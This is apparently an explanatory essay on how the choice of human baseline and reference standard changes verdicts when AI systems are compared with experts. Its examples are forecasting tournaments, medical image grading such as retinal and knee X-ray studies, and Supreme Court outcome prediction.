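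The institute announced a new round of superforecasts for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cited the July post as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance.

Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", although randomised trials had found that teams forecast better than individuals. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues report that the superforecasters spent roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise in a group stage, where they could see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. But the teamwork was limited. Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that even its most basic commissions typically use at least 16 superforecasters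 per question, who revise their forecasts as news arrives.

Whether the lack of updating matters depends on what the buyer needs. ForecastBench takes one set of forecasts per round from both people and AI systems, so its results are relevant to someone who wants a single estimate by Friday. A ministry that will follow a crisis for six months needs a test that lets both update their forecasts.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post raised the opposite concern, that the test was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any particular member's. This objection applies less to the July result, which compares a pooled AI forecast with a pooled human one. Cassi's system collects forecasts from several models, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final answer. Someone choosing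 between one AI model and one superforecaster would need a different comparison.

### Market prices in the question

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price that is usually about ten days old, and some AI systems have copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it gave the exact market price for 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the newer leaders were doing the same.

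In August, Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, with advantages of 0.0220 and 0.0173. Each advantage is statistically significant if tested alone, and Dominus considers that test fair because others had singled out these two before the analysis. If that is right, Cassi's system did more than copy the market price, since a copied price could at best match the market.

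The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some relied on them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Access to prices therefore doesn't give the AI an unfair advantage over the people, but it does change what the test measures:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without prices | 51.5 |
| The same models, with prices | 68.1 |
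| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters and Cassi's system each score about five or six points higher than a person could by copying the market's forecasts. The test therefore shows that both can improve slightly on a market, which is useful to an investor but less useful to someone whose question no market covers.

Good Judgment also doubts that these questions demand much judgment. One of its examples, whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be settled with a sports database. But being able to look up the result afterwards does not necessarily help anyone predict it. A stronger objection is that decision-makers seldom ask such questions, which evaluators could address by collecting questions from decision-makers.

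As better evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they gave a 100 percent chance of a cut while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. Their advantage on that question was tiny. A market forecast of 92 percent scores 0.0064, against a perfect 0 for the superforecasters, and forecasting 100 percent instead of 92 gives a better average score only if such events happen more than 96 percent of the time. The central bank makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test probably covered fewer than 15 of them.

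### How pooling moves the bar

Evaluators can raise or lower a human baseline without asking anyone a new question. When forecasters average their forecasts, the Brier score of the average beats their own average score by exactly the variance of the forecasts:

score of the mean forecast = average individual score − variance of the forecasts

Suppose one forecaster says 90 percent, another says 50 percent, and the event happens. They score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. Their mean forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09, which is better by 0.04, the variance of the two forecasts. An AI that scores 0.11 on this question would score better than the average forecaster but worse than the average forecast.

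The median has no such exact formula, and it can give a noticeably different result. The technical report on the AIA Forecaster, an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives both versions for ForecastBench's human forecasters:

| Group | Brier score of the median | Brier score of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1123 |
| Public | 0.1450 | 0.1586 |

Choosing the mean or the median hardly affects the superforecasters' score. It matters more for the public, probably because some people's wild guesses pull the mean but not the median. An AI that scored 0.150 could correctly be called better than the public by the mean and worse by the median.

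The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on these questions, 0.003 better than the superforecasters' median. The scores from the two ways of pooling the public's forecasts differ by more than four times that amount. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on forecasting bots, says such results are not conclusive evidence that any bot equals a superforecaster, and calls for tests in live tournaments. The AI answered the questions after the outcomes were known, so a web search might have turned up an article written after the event.

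### Different verdicts from one tournament

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs live tournaments in which AI bots compete with ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their excellent records. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals have three days for each question, and can see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots have 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' forecasts.

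Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that do best on questions the professionals don't answer, so a bot that qualified by luck gets no head start in the match. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the score is

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If an event occurs after the bots gave it 60 percent and the professionals 75 percent, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75), or about −22.

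The bots lost by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer. That is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 75 percent and one of 74.8 percent.

The gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't show that the teams were equal, because the p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 points in either direction. The summer result is closer to a tie than the spring result but less precise, since the spring interval was narrower, from −4.87 to 2.37.

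Other comparisons from the same summer tournament give different verdicts:

| Comparison | Result | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten bots as a team, against ten professionals as a team | −0.26 points | Too close to call |
| All 274 bots as a team, against ten professionals as a team | −12.08 points | Professionals |
| Best individual professionals, against the best bot | Four professionals ahead of every bot | Professionals |
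| Best bot, against each professional | Ahead of six of the ten | Bot |

The large team did badly because most of the 274 bots were weaker than the top ten, and their forecasts shifted the median. A customer could avoid this by using only bots with good records, so the score of −12.08 is a better measure of the average quality of entries than of what AI can do.

Individually, four professionals beat every bot, but the bots' team nearly matched the professionals' team. One reason may be that bots gain more from pooling their forecasts. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals could read each other's forecasts before the question closed, so their answers may have varied less and gained less from pooling.

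The last row of the table overstates how good the bots are, because the best of 274 entries will have had some luck. Even so, the best bot passes if the rule is that an AI must beat at least half of the people, but fails if it must match the best person. An organisation that would otherwise hire one of the ten professionals, without knowing which is best, might reasonably prefer the bot. One that could hire all ten has no clear reason to switch, other than cost and speed.

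The comparison also depends on how the results are counted. In the spring, the professionals' team scored higher on 64 percent of the 99 questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would occur about 1 percent of the time. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, which brought the average gap close to zero. The margins would matter to someone who placed equal bets on each question, while a newspaper that wanted the more accurate forecast on as many questions as possible would choose the professionals.

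Metaculus also ranked individuals by their total points, which penalises anyone who misses questions. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot on this measure. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th after answering only 71 questions. It would have beaten six of the ten professionals on average score per question, although its average was less certain because it had answered fewer questions.

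How well an AI appears to perform also depends on who enters the competition. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, bots compete with members of the site's community. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that the bots equal human forecasters.

### Long-run risks

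Checking forecasts against outcomes is little help if the outcomes are decades away. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks of disasters caused by AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked alone at first, then in teams, and received rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

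The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent, and the experts' was 6 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' estimate was 0.38 percent and the AI specialists' was 3 percent. Months of argument did little to bring the groups' estimates closer together.

By 2025, enough of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved for the institute to compare the groups' accuracy. It found no significant difference, so the forecasters' records gave little reason to prefer either group's long-run view. Four years without extinction also provide little evidence, raising the odds in favour of the 1 percent estimate by only about 0.3 percent if each group's estimated risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100.

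Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems did so in July 2025. Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. An AI solved one in September. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about the Olympiad, which slightly favours their judgment on AI, but predicting progress on a mathematics contest is a different task from predicting whether AI will kill everyone.

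The same difficulty applies to AI systems. A good score on questions that resolve within a year does not show that a system can forecast the year 2100, and its skill may not even carry over to other short-term questions. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election.

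### Reciprocal scoring

The economist Ezra Karger, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, and their colleague Joshua Monrad proposed a way to score such forecasts without waiting, called reciprocal scoring. It works as follows:

1. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The organiser rewards forecasters for how close they come to that median.

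The reasoning is that a forecaster who doesn't know what the other group thinks, but knows its members are skilled and careful, should expect them to arrive near the truth, so the best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer. In an experiment on questions that did resolve, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method for its long-run questions.

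Reciprocal scoring's main weakness is that it discourages forecasters from reporting what only they know. Suppose an engineer has seen unpublished results and believes that a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, but expects the other group's median to be 1 percent. With squared errors, the engineer expects a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 for answering honestly and none for answering 1 percent. The "surprisingly popular" method also asks people to predict others' answers, but it uses the predictions to find an informed minority.

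Scoring an AI by its distance from the superforecasters' median also rewards it for repeating their mistakes. If an AI in 2022 had given a 60 percent chance of a gold-medal performance by 2025, its squared distance from the median would have been (0.60 − 0.023)² = 0.33. An AI that repeated the superforecasters' 2.3 percent would have scored a perfect 0. Once the event happened, a forecast of 60 percent had a Brier score of 0.16, and a forecast of 2.3 percent had a score of 0.95.

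The choice of people then determines both the reference standard and the comparison group. An AI that estimates a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 gets a perfect reciprocal score against the superforecasters and a worse one against the experts, and an AI that estimates 6 percent gets the reverse. Reporting both scores shows only which group the AI agrees with.

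## Medicine, where later outcomes can show that the experts were wrong

A doctor's judgment, like a forecast, can turn out to be wrong. But the evidence usually arrives late, covers only some patients, and comes after treatment.

When evidence about outcomes does arrive, it can overturn a belief that many experts shared. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to patients who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The treatment seemed sensible because these heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then assigned 1,498 of these patients at random to one of the drugs or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A panel of cardiologists from 1985 would probably have marked down an AI that advised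 against the drugs.

### Kinds of medical reference standard

Evaluators of medical AI use several kinds of reference standard:

| Reference standard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or laboratory test | A pathologist examines tissue from a mole | Doctors mostly biopsy what already worries them, and pathologists also disagree |
| Another device | A detailed scan checks a photograph of the eye | The second device makes errors too |
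| Follow-up | A scan a year later shows whether a joint has worsened | It is slow, and treatment may change the result |
| Patient's report | A patient scores the pain in each knee | People use pain scales differently |
| Adjudicated panel | Three specialists discuss a scan until they agree | They may share a mistake |
| Majority vote | Three specialists grade a scan separately | Two of them can overlook the same thing |
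| One reader's label | A radiologist's original report | One person's slips and habits become the answer |
| Diagnosis code | An entry in a hospital record | Many sick people never receive a diagnosis |

The best choice depends on the question, so the table isn't a ranking. For example, a biopsy can show that a lump is cancer, but not whether the cancer would ever have harmed the patient.

A poor reference standard can make a useful AI look bad. *Deep learning based phenotyping of medical images improves power for gene discovery* describes an AI that examined 28,725 low-dose X-ray scans of knees and found 3,016 people with arthritis, while only 1,085 had a diagnosis code for it. An evaluator who trusted the codes would have counted at least 64 percent of the AI's positive findings as false alarms. Clinicians who checked 100 people by hand confirmed visible signs of arthritis, although those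 signs alone may not justify a diagnosis.

Experts' predictions can also be a poor reference standard. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists tried to predict which knees would get worse within 12 months. Their areas under the curve (AUC) were 57.8 and 59.7 percent. The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen knee that got worse as riskier than one that didn't, so guessing would score 50 percent. An AI that predicted every case correctly would often have disagreed with both radiologists.

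### What the FDA asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is its current guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans. Companies may follow its recommendations or use another approach that satisfies the law.

The typical design is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians read the same set of scans with and without the software. If they read the same scans in two sessions, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they forget their earlier answers. The usual comparison group is clinicians working without the software. For one class of these products, regulations also require the software to improve the readers' performance. An AI that is more accurate than every radiologist in the study could therefore still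 fail if the radiologists ignored its advice.

In its guidance, the FDA lets the company choose the reference standard but asks for a rationale. If clinicians supply the answers, the company should report how many there were, their qualifications and instructions, what patient information they had, and how it combined their opinions. These clinicians should not also be readers in the study, presumably because people tend to agree with answers they helped to write. The confidence intervals should allow for differences among readers and cases and, where appropriate, for "truth variability", which is inconsistency among the clinicians who set the answers. The guidance sets no minimum number of these clinicians and doesn't specify whether they should vote or adjudicate.

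The FDA has no equivalent guidance for chatbots and other generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on a competency-based approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Companies would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance clinically. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical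 robots next year*).

### How adjudication changed the grades of retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early AI systems for detecting it were trained on majority votes and evaluated against them. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested whether adjudication would give different answers from majority voting.

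Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. The discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, about 6 percent, and raised it on 97 of those. By the agreed grades, 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. The majority had missed 25 of them, or 11.9 percent, and had graded 22 of those as showing no disease.

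The choice of standard also affected how good the AI systems seemed. The table gives their AUC for detecting at least moderate disease:

| AI system | Scored against the majority vote | Scored against the adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier system with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Improved system | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The majority vote made the two weaker systems look more accurate than the adjudicated grades did, and so hid much of the final improvement. From the second row to the third, the AUC rose by 0.008 when measured against the majority vote and by 0.026 when measured against the adjudicated grades. The improved system may have had an advantage, because its developers had tuned it on 3,737 other photographs that specialists had adjudicated in much the same way.

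Some of the changed grades corrected plain oversights. A separate group of three ophthalmologists had graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the agreed grade on 193 of them. The most common reason, in 36 percent of these cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20 percent involved marks that can look like disease but come from things like dust on the lens.

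Other changes were closer to a choice of convention. The specialists found the official definitions too vague for some photographs, such as those with many small haemorrhages, and settled on more precise ones. A different panel might have chosen different definitions. They also said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice, so an ordinary doctor could lose marks for missing a distinction that clinicians seldom make.

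The choice between the AI and a doctor also depends heavily on the acceptance rule. Against the adjudicated grades, the improved system missed 6 of the 210 photographs with at least moderate disease and raised 123 false alarms, while one of the ophthalmologists missed about 52 and raised about 14. A screening programme with doctors available to check the positives might prefer the AI, but a clinic with a long waiting list might not.

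Today, some evaluators adjudicate, as the German trial of an urgent-care app did with its three general practitioners, and others still rely on votes or on labels from public data sets. A few use more than one standard. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep professionals mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with and without an AI's help. They scored the results against both the clinical labels used to train the AI and a statistical consensus of several scorers. By the clinical labels, the AI and the people it helped did significantly better than people alone. That comparison favours the AI, which could learn the labellers' habits during training.

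### Fifty knee X-rays and two sets of answers

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how changing the reference standard can change a study's conclusion even when the participants' behavior stays the same. In the experiment, the researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. They chose students without medical training because they wanted to know whether non-experts with AI help could label medical images cheaply.

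Each student judged all 50 images twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI and once without. The researchers chose at random which session came first. In the AI session, students first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it, and could change their answer. The AI was deliberately imperfect and matched the public labels on 35 of the 50 images.

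Those labels came from a public collection of X-rays graded from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe). The researchers had left out images with grade 1, which means doubtful. By the public labels, 25 of the 50 knees were healthy and 25 had arthritis. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.002).

The researchers then had a new panel of one board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images without seeing the public labels or the AI's answers. The panelists graded separately, then discussed the images on which they hadn't clearly agreed. They called 23 of the 50 images doubtful. Of the 25 knees with a "healthy" public label, they graded 14 as doubtful and 5 as arthritis. Of the 25 labelled as arthritis, they graded 9 as doubtful and none as healthy.

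On the 27 images that the panel could classify, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent with AI help, but the increase was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Twenty-one of the 27 showed arthritis, so a student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 77.8 percent.

The weaker result doesn't prove that the AI was useless. With fewer images, the estimate is less certain, and a secondary test on the same 27 images did find a significant benefit (p = 0.037). Other ways of scoring the same answers help to explain the difference. In the table, an odds ratio of 1.23 means that the odds of a correct answer were 23 percent higher with the AI's help:

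| Reference standard | Images | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Public labels, only images the panel could classify | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Public labels, only images the panel called doubtful | 23 | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Panel, doubtful images left out | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as arthritis | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

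On the 27 clearer images, the public labels and the panel give almost the same estimate. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images the panel couldn't classify. On those, the AI led students to change 116 answers to match the public label and 26 to contradict it. The AI was trained on similar public labels, so the students may have learned from it how that collection labels borderline knees.

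The last two rows are the best test of the labels themselves, because they include all 50 images. If doubtful knees count as healthy, the AI's help has almost no measurable effect.

Other findings also depended on which labels were used. "Over-reliance", when a student accepted a wrong answer from the AI, made up 15.6 percent of answers when scored against the public labels and 7.8 percent against the panel's grades. All of these errors were missed cases of arthritis when doubtful images were left out, but 247 of 354 were false alarms when doubtful images were counted as healthy. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the public labels, but the link disappeared by the panel's grades.

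The new panel's grades may also be wrong. Its members' initial agreement had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on whether the knee had arthritis. Two of the three members were still in training. The panel graded knees as somewhat worse on average than the public labels did, and sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical initial ratings. Baltay and colleagues accept that their panel may simply have been stricter. The experiment therefore shows that the conclusion depends on which experts supply the answers, but not which experts were right.

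### Why more experts don't cure a shared error

A larger panel would have made the knee grades more stable. It would not have removed a mistake that every radiologist had learned. Suppose that doctors estimate joint damage on a scale from 0 to 100. Their training makes them all underestimate it by b points on average, and their individual estimates scatter around that with a standard deviation of s. The expected squared error of the average of n doctors is

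error = b² + s² / n

If b and s are both 10, one doctor has an expected squared error of 200. Three doctors reduce it to 133, ten to 110 and a hundred to 101. No number of doctors can bring it below 100.

Discussion among experts helps only if at least one of them has reason to doubt what the others learned. This would also be true of a larger panel of psychiatrists rating chatbots, or of more physicians grading answers for HealthBench.

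Recruiting experts with different training can expose a shared error, as can a fact that doesn't pass through the experts at all.

### Training on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Patients' reports of pain can provide a check on experts' judgments. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or the grades may miss something in the knee. Radiologists everywhere learn the standard scale, which researchers developed decades ago by studying white British patients.

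In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and colleagues tested these explanations with X-rays and pain scores from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained an AI to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray, without using radiologists' grades as the answers. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with equally severe knees, by each measure of severity:

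| Measure of severity | Remaining gap (100-point scale) | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| AI's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

According to National Academies slides on the research, if an AI can predict pain from a picture of the knee, the pain is in the knee rather than "in the head". The AI's score also explained twice as much of the gap in pain between income groups as the radiologists' grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education levels.

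The AI explained less of the racial gap when the researchers retrained it without any Black patients. It then explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times when it was trained on equally large sets that included Black patients.

An evaluator who used radiologists' grades as the reference standard would have marked this AI down for detecting damage that the grades miss. An AI trained to copy the grades would have scored better, even though it explained less. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* tested an AI trained to copy grades on 359 people in their seventies, and compared its grades and clinicians' grades with reported pain and difficulty in moving. Among women, the AI's grades matched those reports about as well as the clinicians' grades did.

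In a simulation, using the AI's score in place of the radiologists' grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for joint replacement, from 11 to 22 percent. Nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The AI also predicted individual patients' pain only weakly, explaining 16 percent of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10 percent for the radiologists' grade.

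### Outcomes have biases of their own

Outcomes aren't necessarily a better reference standard than experts' opinions. Reported pain depends on mood, sleep, other illnesses and access to painkillers, and two people can give the same pain different numbers. If any of these influences correlates with something visible on an X-ray, an AI could use it to predict pain, and the prediction would wrongly seem to reflect the condition of the knee. For example, the image might reveal a patient's weight, or which clinic's machine took it. Pierson and colleagues checked for both and found no evidence that the AI relied on either. The AI also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did within racial groups, so it wasn't just recognising race. But the researchers couldn't identify which features of the knee it used, so some other influence remains possible.

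Records of spending and treatment can be worse. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites research that found a system for allocating health care can put Black patients at a disadvantage when it uses health costs as the measure. If a group of patients has trouble getting care, hospitals spend less on them, and an AI that predicts costs will rate them as healthier than they are.

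Another problem is that only some patients get a definite answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and that doctors biopsy 200 moles, including 80 of the cancers. If an evaluator uses only the biopsied moles, the doctors appear to have missed nothing. If an AI also spots 10 of the 20 cancers that the doctors left alone, the evaluator would ignore these, or count them as false alarms after assuming that moles without a biopsy are harmless. The FDA warns about both errors, calling the first "verification bias" and giving the second as an example of an imperfect reference standard. Following up the other 800 moles would reveal most of the missed cancers, and following up a random sample would give an estimate of how many there were.

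Treatment creates a subtler problem because it can prevent the event that would have confirmed a correct warning. Suppose an AI sorts 2,000 patients into two equal groups, one with a 20 percent risk of a heart attack and the other with a 5 percent risk. The hospital treats everyone in the high-risk group, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of their heart attacks. Both groups then have a heart attack rate of 5 percent. The AI's warnings look worthless if judged by outcomes alone, although they led to treatment that prevented 150 heart attacks.

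Evaluators can reduce this problem by running the AI silently for a while, so that its warnings can't affect anyone's care. Doctors will still treat the patients who worry them, so the AI may lose credit for the most obvious cases. A randomised trial avoids the difficulty by testing instead whether patients do better when their doctors use the AI. It needs many patients and tests the AI together with the doctors' response to it, but hospitals often want to know that combined effect.

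### Reporting results under more than one standard

When every available standard has faults, an evaluator can show how far the verdict depends on the choice. Baltay and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they built the reference standard, how well the experts agreed, which way the errors ran and how they handled ambiguous cases. With two or more standards, the evaluator could also follow these steps:

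1. Choose a main standard before seeing any scores, and explain why it suits the decision that the AI will affect.
2. Score the AI and the comparison group on the same cases under each standard, with confidence intervals. If one standard leaves cases out, give the other standard's result on the remaining cases as well.
3. List the cases on which the standards differ, and count how often the AI sided with each.
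4. State who or what produced each standard, what information they had, and whether the AI learned from the same source.
5. Apply the acceptance rule under each standard, and report every verdict instead of an average.

Suppose a hospital compares an AI with its junior doctors on whether patients with chest pain need admission. It scores them against a panel of three cardiologists, and against whether the patient had a heart attack within 30 days:

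| | Agrees with the panel | Agrees with the 30-day outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 80% | 70% |
| AI | 74% | 78% |

If the rule is "no worse than the junior doctors", the AI fails when judged against the panel and passes when judged against the outcome. Averaging the two columns would put it one point ahead and hide the conflict. The hospital should look at the patients whose outcomes differed from the panel's judgment. If many of them avoided a heart attack because the hospital admitted and treated them, the panel was probably right. If they went home untreated and stayed well, the AI may have recognised that their risk was lower than the cardiologists thought.

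A report on the knee X-rays would show that the AI helped students match the public labels, but that its benefit was small or undetectable when measured against the panel's grades. A company that needs more labels in the style of the public collection might still want the AI, but a clinic that counts doubtful knees as healthy would have little reason to use it.

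## Law, where the ruling used as the answer may itself be disputed

A court nearly always gives an official answer, whereas medical outcomes often arrive late or not at all. Evaluators can easily use the court's answer as the reference standard for any legal AI, but whether this makes sense depends on what the AI is for.

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial. An AI could be asked whether the judge will release the defendant, whether the judge should, and whether the defendant would return to court if released. Suppose the AI answers yes to all three and the judge jails the defendant. The AI was wrong about the first question but may have been right about the second. Nobody can check its answer to the third, because the defendant was not released.

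| Task | Reference standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what a court will do | The ruling | It shows which side won, not which side was right |
| Decide what a court should do | A clear legal rule if there is one, otherwise the range of answers that qualified judges could defend | Qualified judges disagree about the range |
| Predict what a defendant will do | The defendant's later conduct | Nobody observes it for defendants in jail |

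### Predicting what a court will do

*The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) describes the best-known contest between people and a machine in this field. A statistical model and a group of legal experts predicted whether the US Supreme Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling in each case argued in its 2002 term. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as the type of petitioner (the side asking the Court to overturn the ruling) and whether the ruling was liberal or conservative. It did not use the legal arguments.

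*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared a model's predictions with those of 83 experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. The experts could read whatever they liked, but they worked alone and answered before oral argument. The model correctly predicted 75.0 percent of the 68 cases, while 59.1 percent of the experts' 171 predictions were correct.

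The model's lead depends on whether it is compared with individual experts or with their majority. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21. In the other seven, only two experts answered and they disagreed. The majority scored 58.8 percent if those seven count as failures and 65.6 percent if they are excluded. The model's lead over the individual experts was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but that test treats several predictions about one case as independent. The model's lead over the majority was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

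The experts predicted 67.9 percent of individual justices' votes correctly, slightly more than the model's 66.7 percent. But a forecaster can get eight of nine votes right and still name the wrong winner if the ninth vote decided the case. In 2002 Sandra Day O'Connor often cast the deciding vote, and the experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's. A client deciding whether to settle mainly needs to know who will win, so the model would have been more useful to that client.

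Both sides should also have been compared with a trivial strategy, such as always predicting "reverse." Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, notes that the Court has historically ruled for petitioners at least 66 percent of the time, largely because it seldom takes a case just to affirm the lower court's ruling. In a typical term, that strategy would have done better than the experts did in 2002.

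*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Stiglitz trained the language model Llama 3.1 on rulings, briefs and oral arguments from the US Supreme Court's 2010 to 2023 terms, then tested it on 56 cases from the 2024 term. The human baseline was the crowd on FantasySCOTUS, a website where people predict the Court's decisions.

| Forecaster | Winners | Individual votes |
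|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 81% |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| The 2004 method, retrained on recent cases | 72% | 68% |

The model's five-case lead over the constant guess is less secure than it looks because it rests on only nine predictions. Stiglitz's figures imply that the model predicted "affirm" in nine cases and was right in seven. In the other 47 it predicted "reverse", as the constant guess did. Coin flips would get at least seven out of nine right about 9 percent of the time.

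The model's lead over the crowd is three or four cases, though the crowd had better information. Its members could read commentary and change their answers until the Court ruled, while the model had to answer when oral argument ended. The crowd's 76 percent also doesn't show that people have improved since 2002, because the experts then had to answer even earlier. The best individual players have predicted up to 85 percent of cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Stiglitz's model would therefore fail an acceptance rule based on the best player, although the top scorer among thousands of players has probably also been lucky.

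General-purpose language models do about as well without special training. Stiglitz cites research by Amit Haim and colleagues in which these models correctly predicted the winner in 76 to 82 percent of cases from the 2023 term, slightly less often than the crowd did. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken, on every case argued in the 2025 term. They concluded that the usual accuracy measures overstated the models' ability, since much of the accuracy on votes came from knowing which justices usually side together. The models also predicted too many ideological splits in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

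Old cases make a poor test because a model may remember how they ended. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts of 110 divided Supreme Court cases and asked the central legal question in each. The models gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute mostly to recall. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using cases decided after the model's training data ends, or cases that are still pending.

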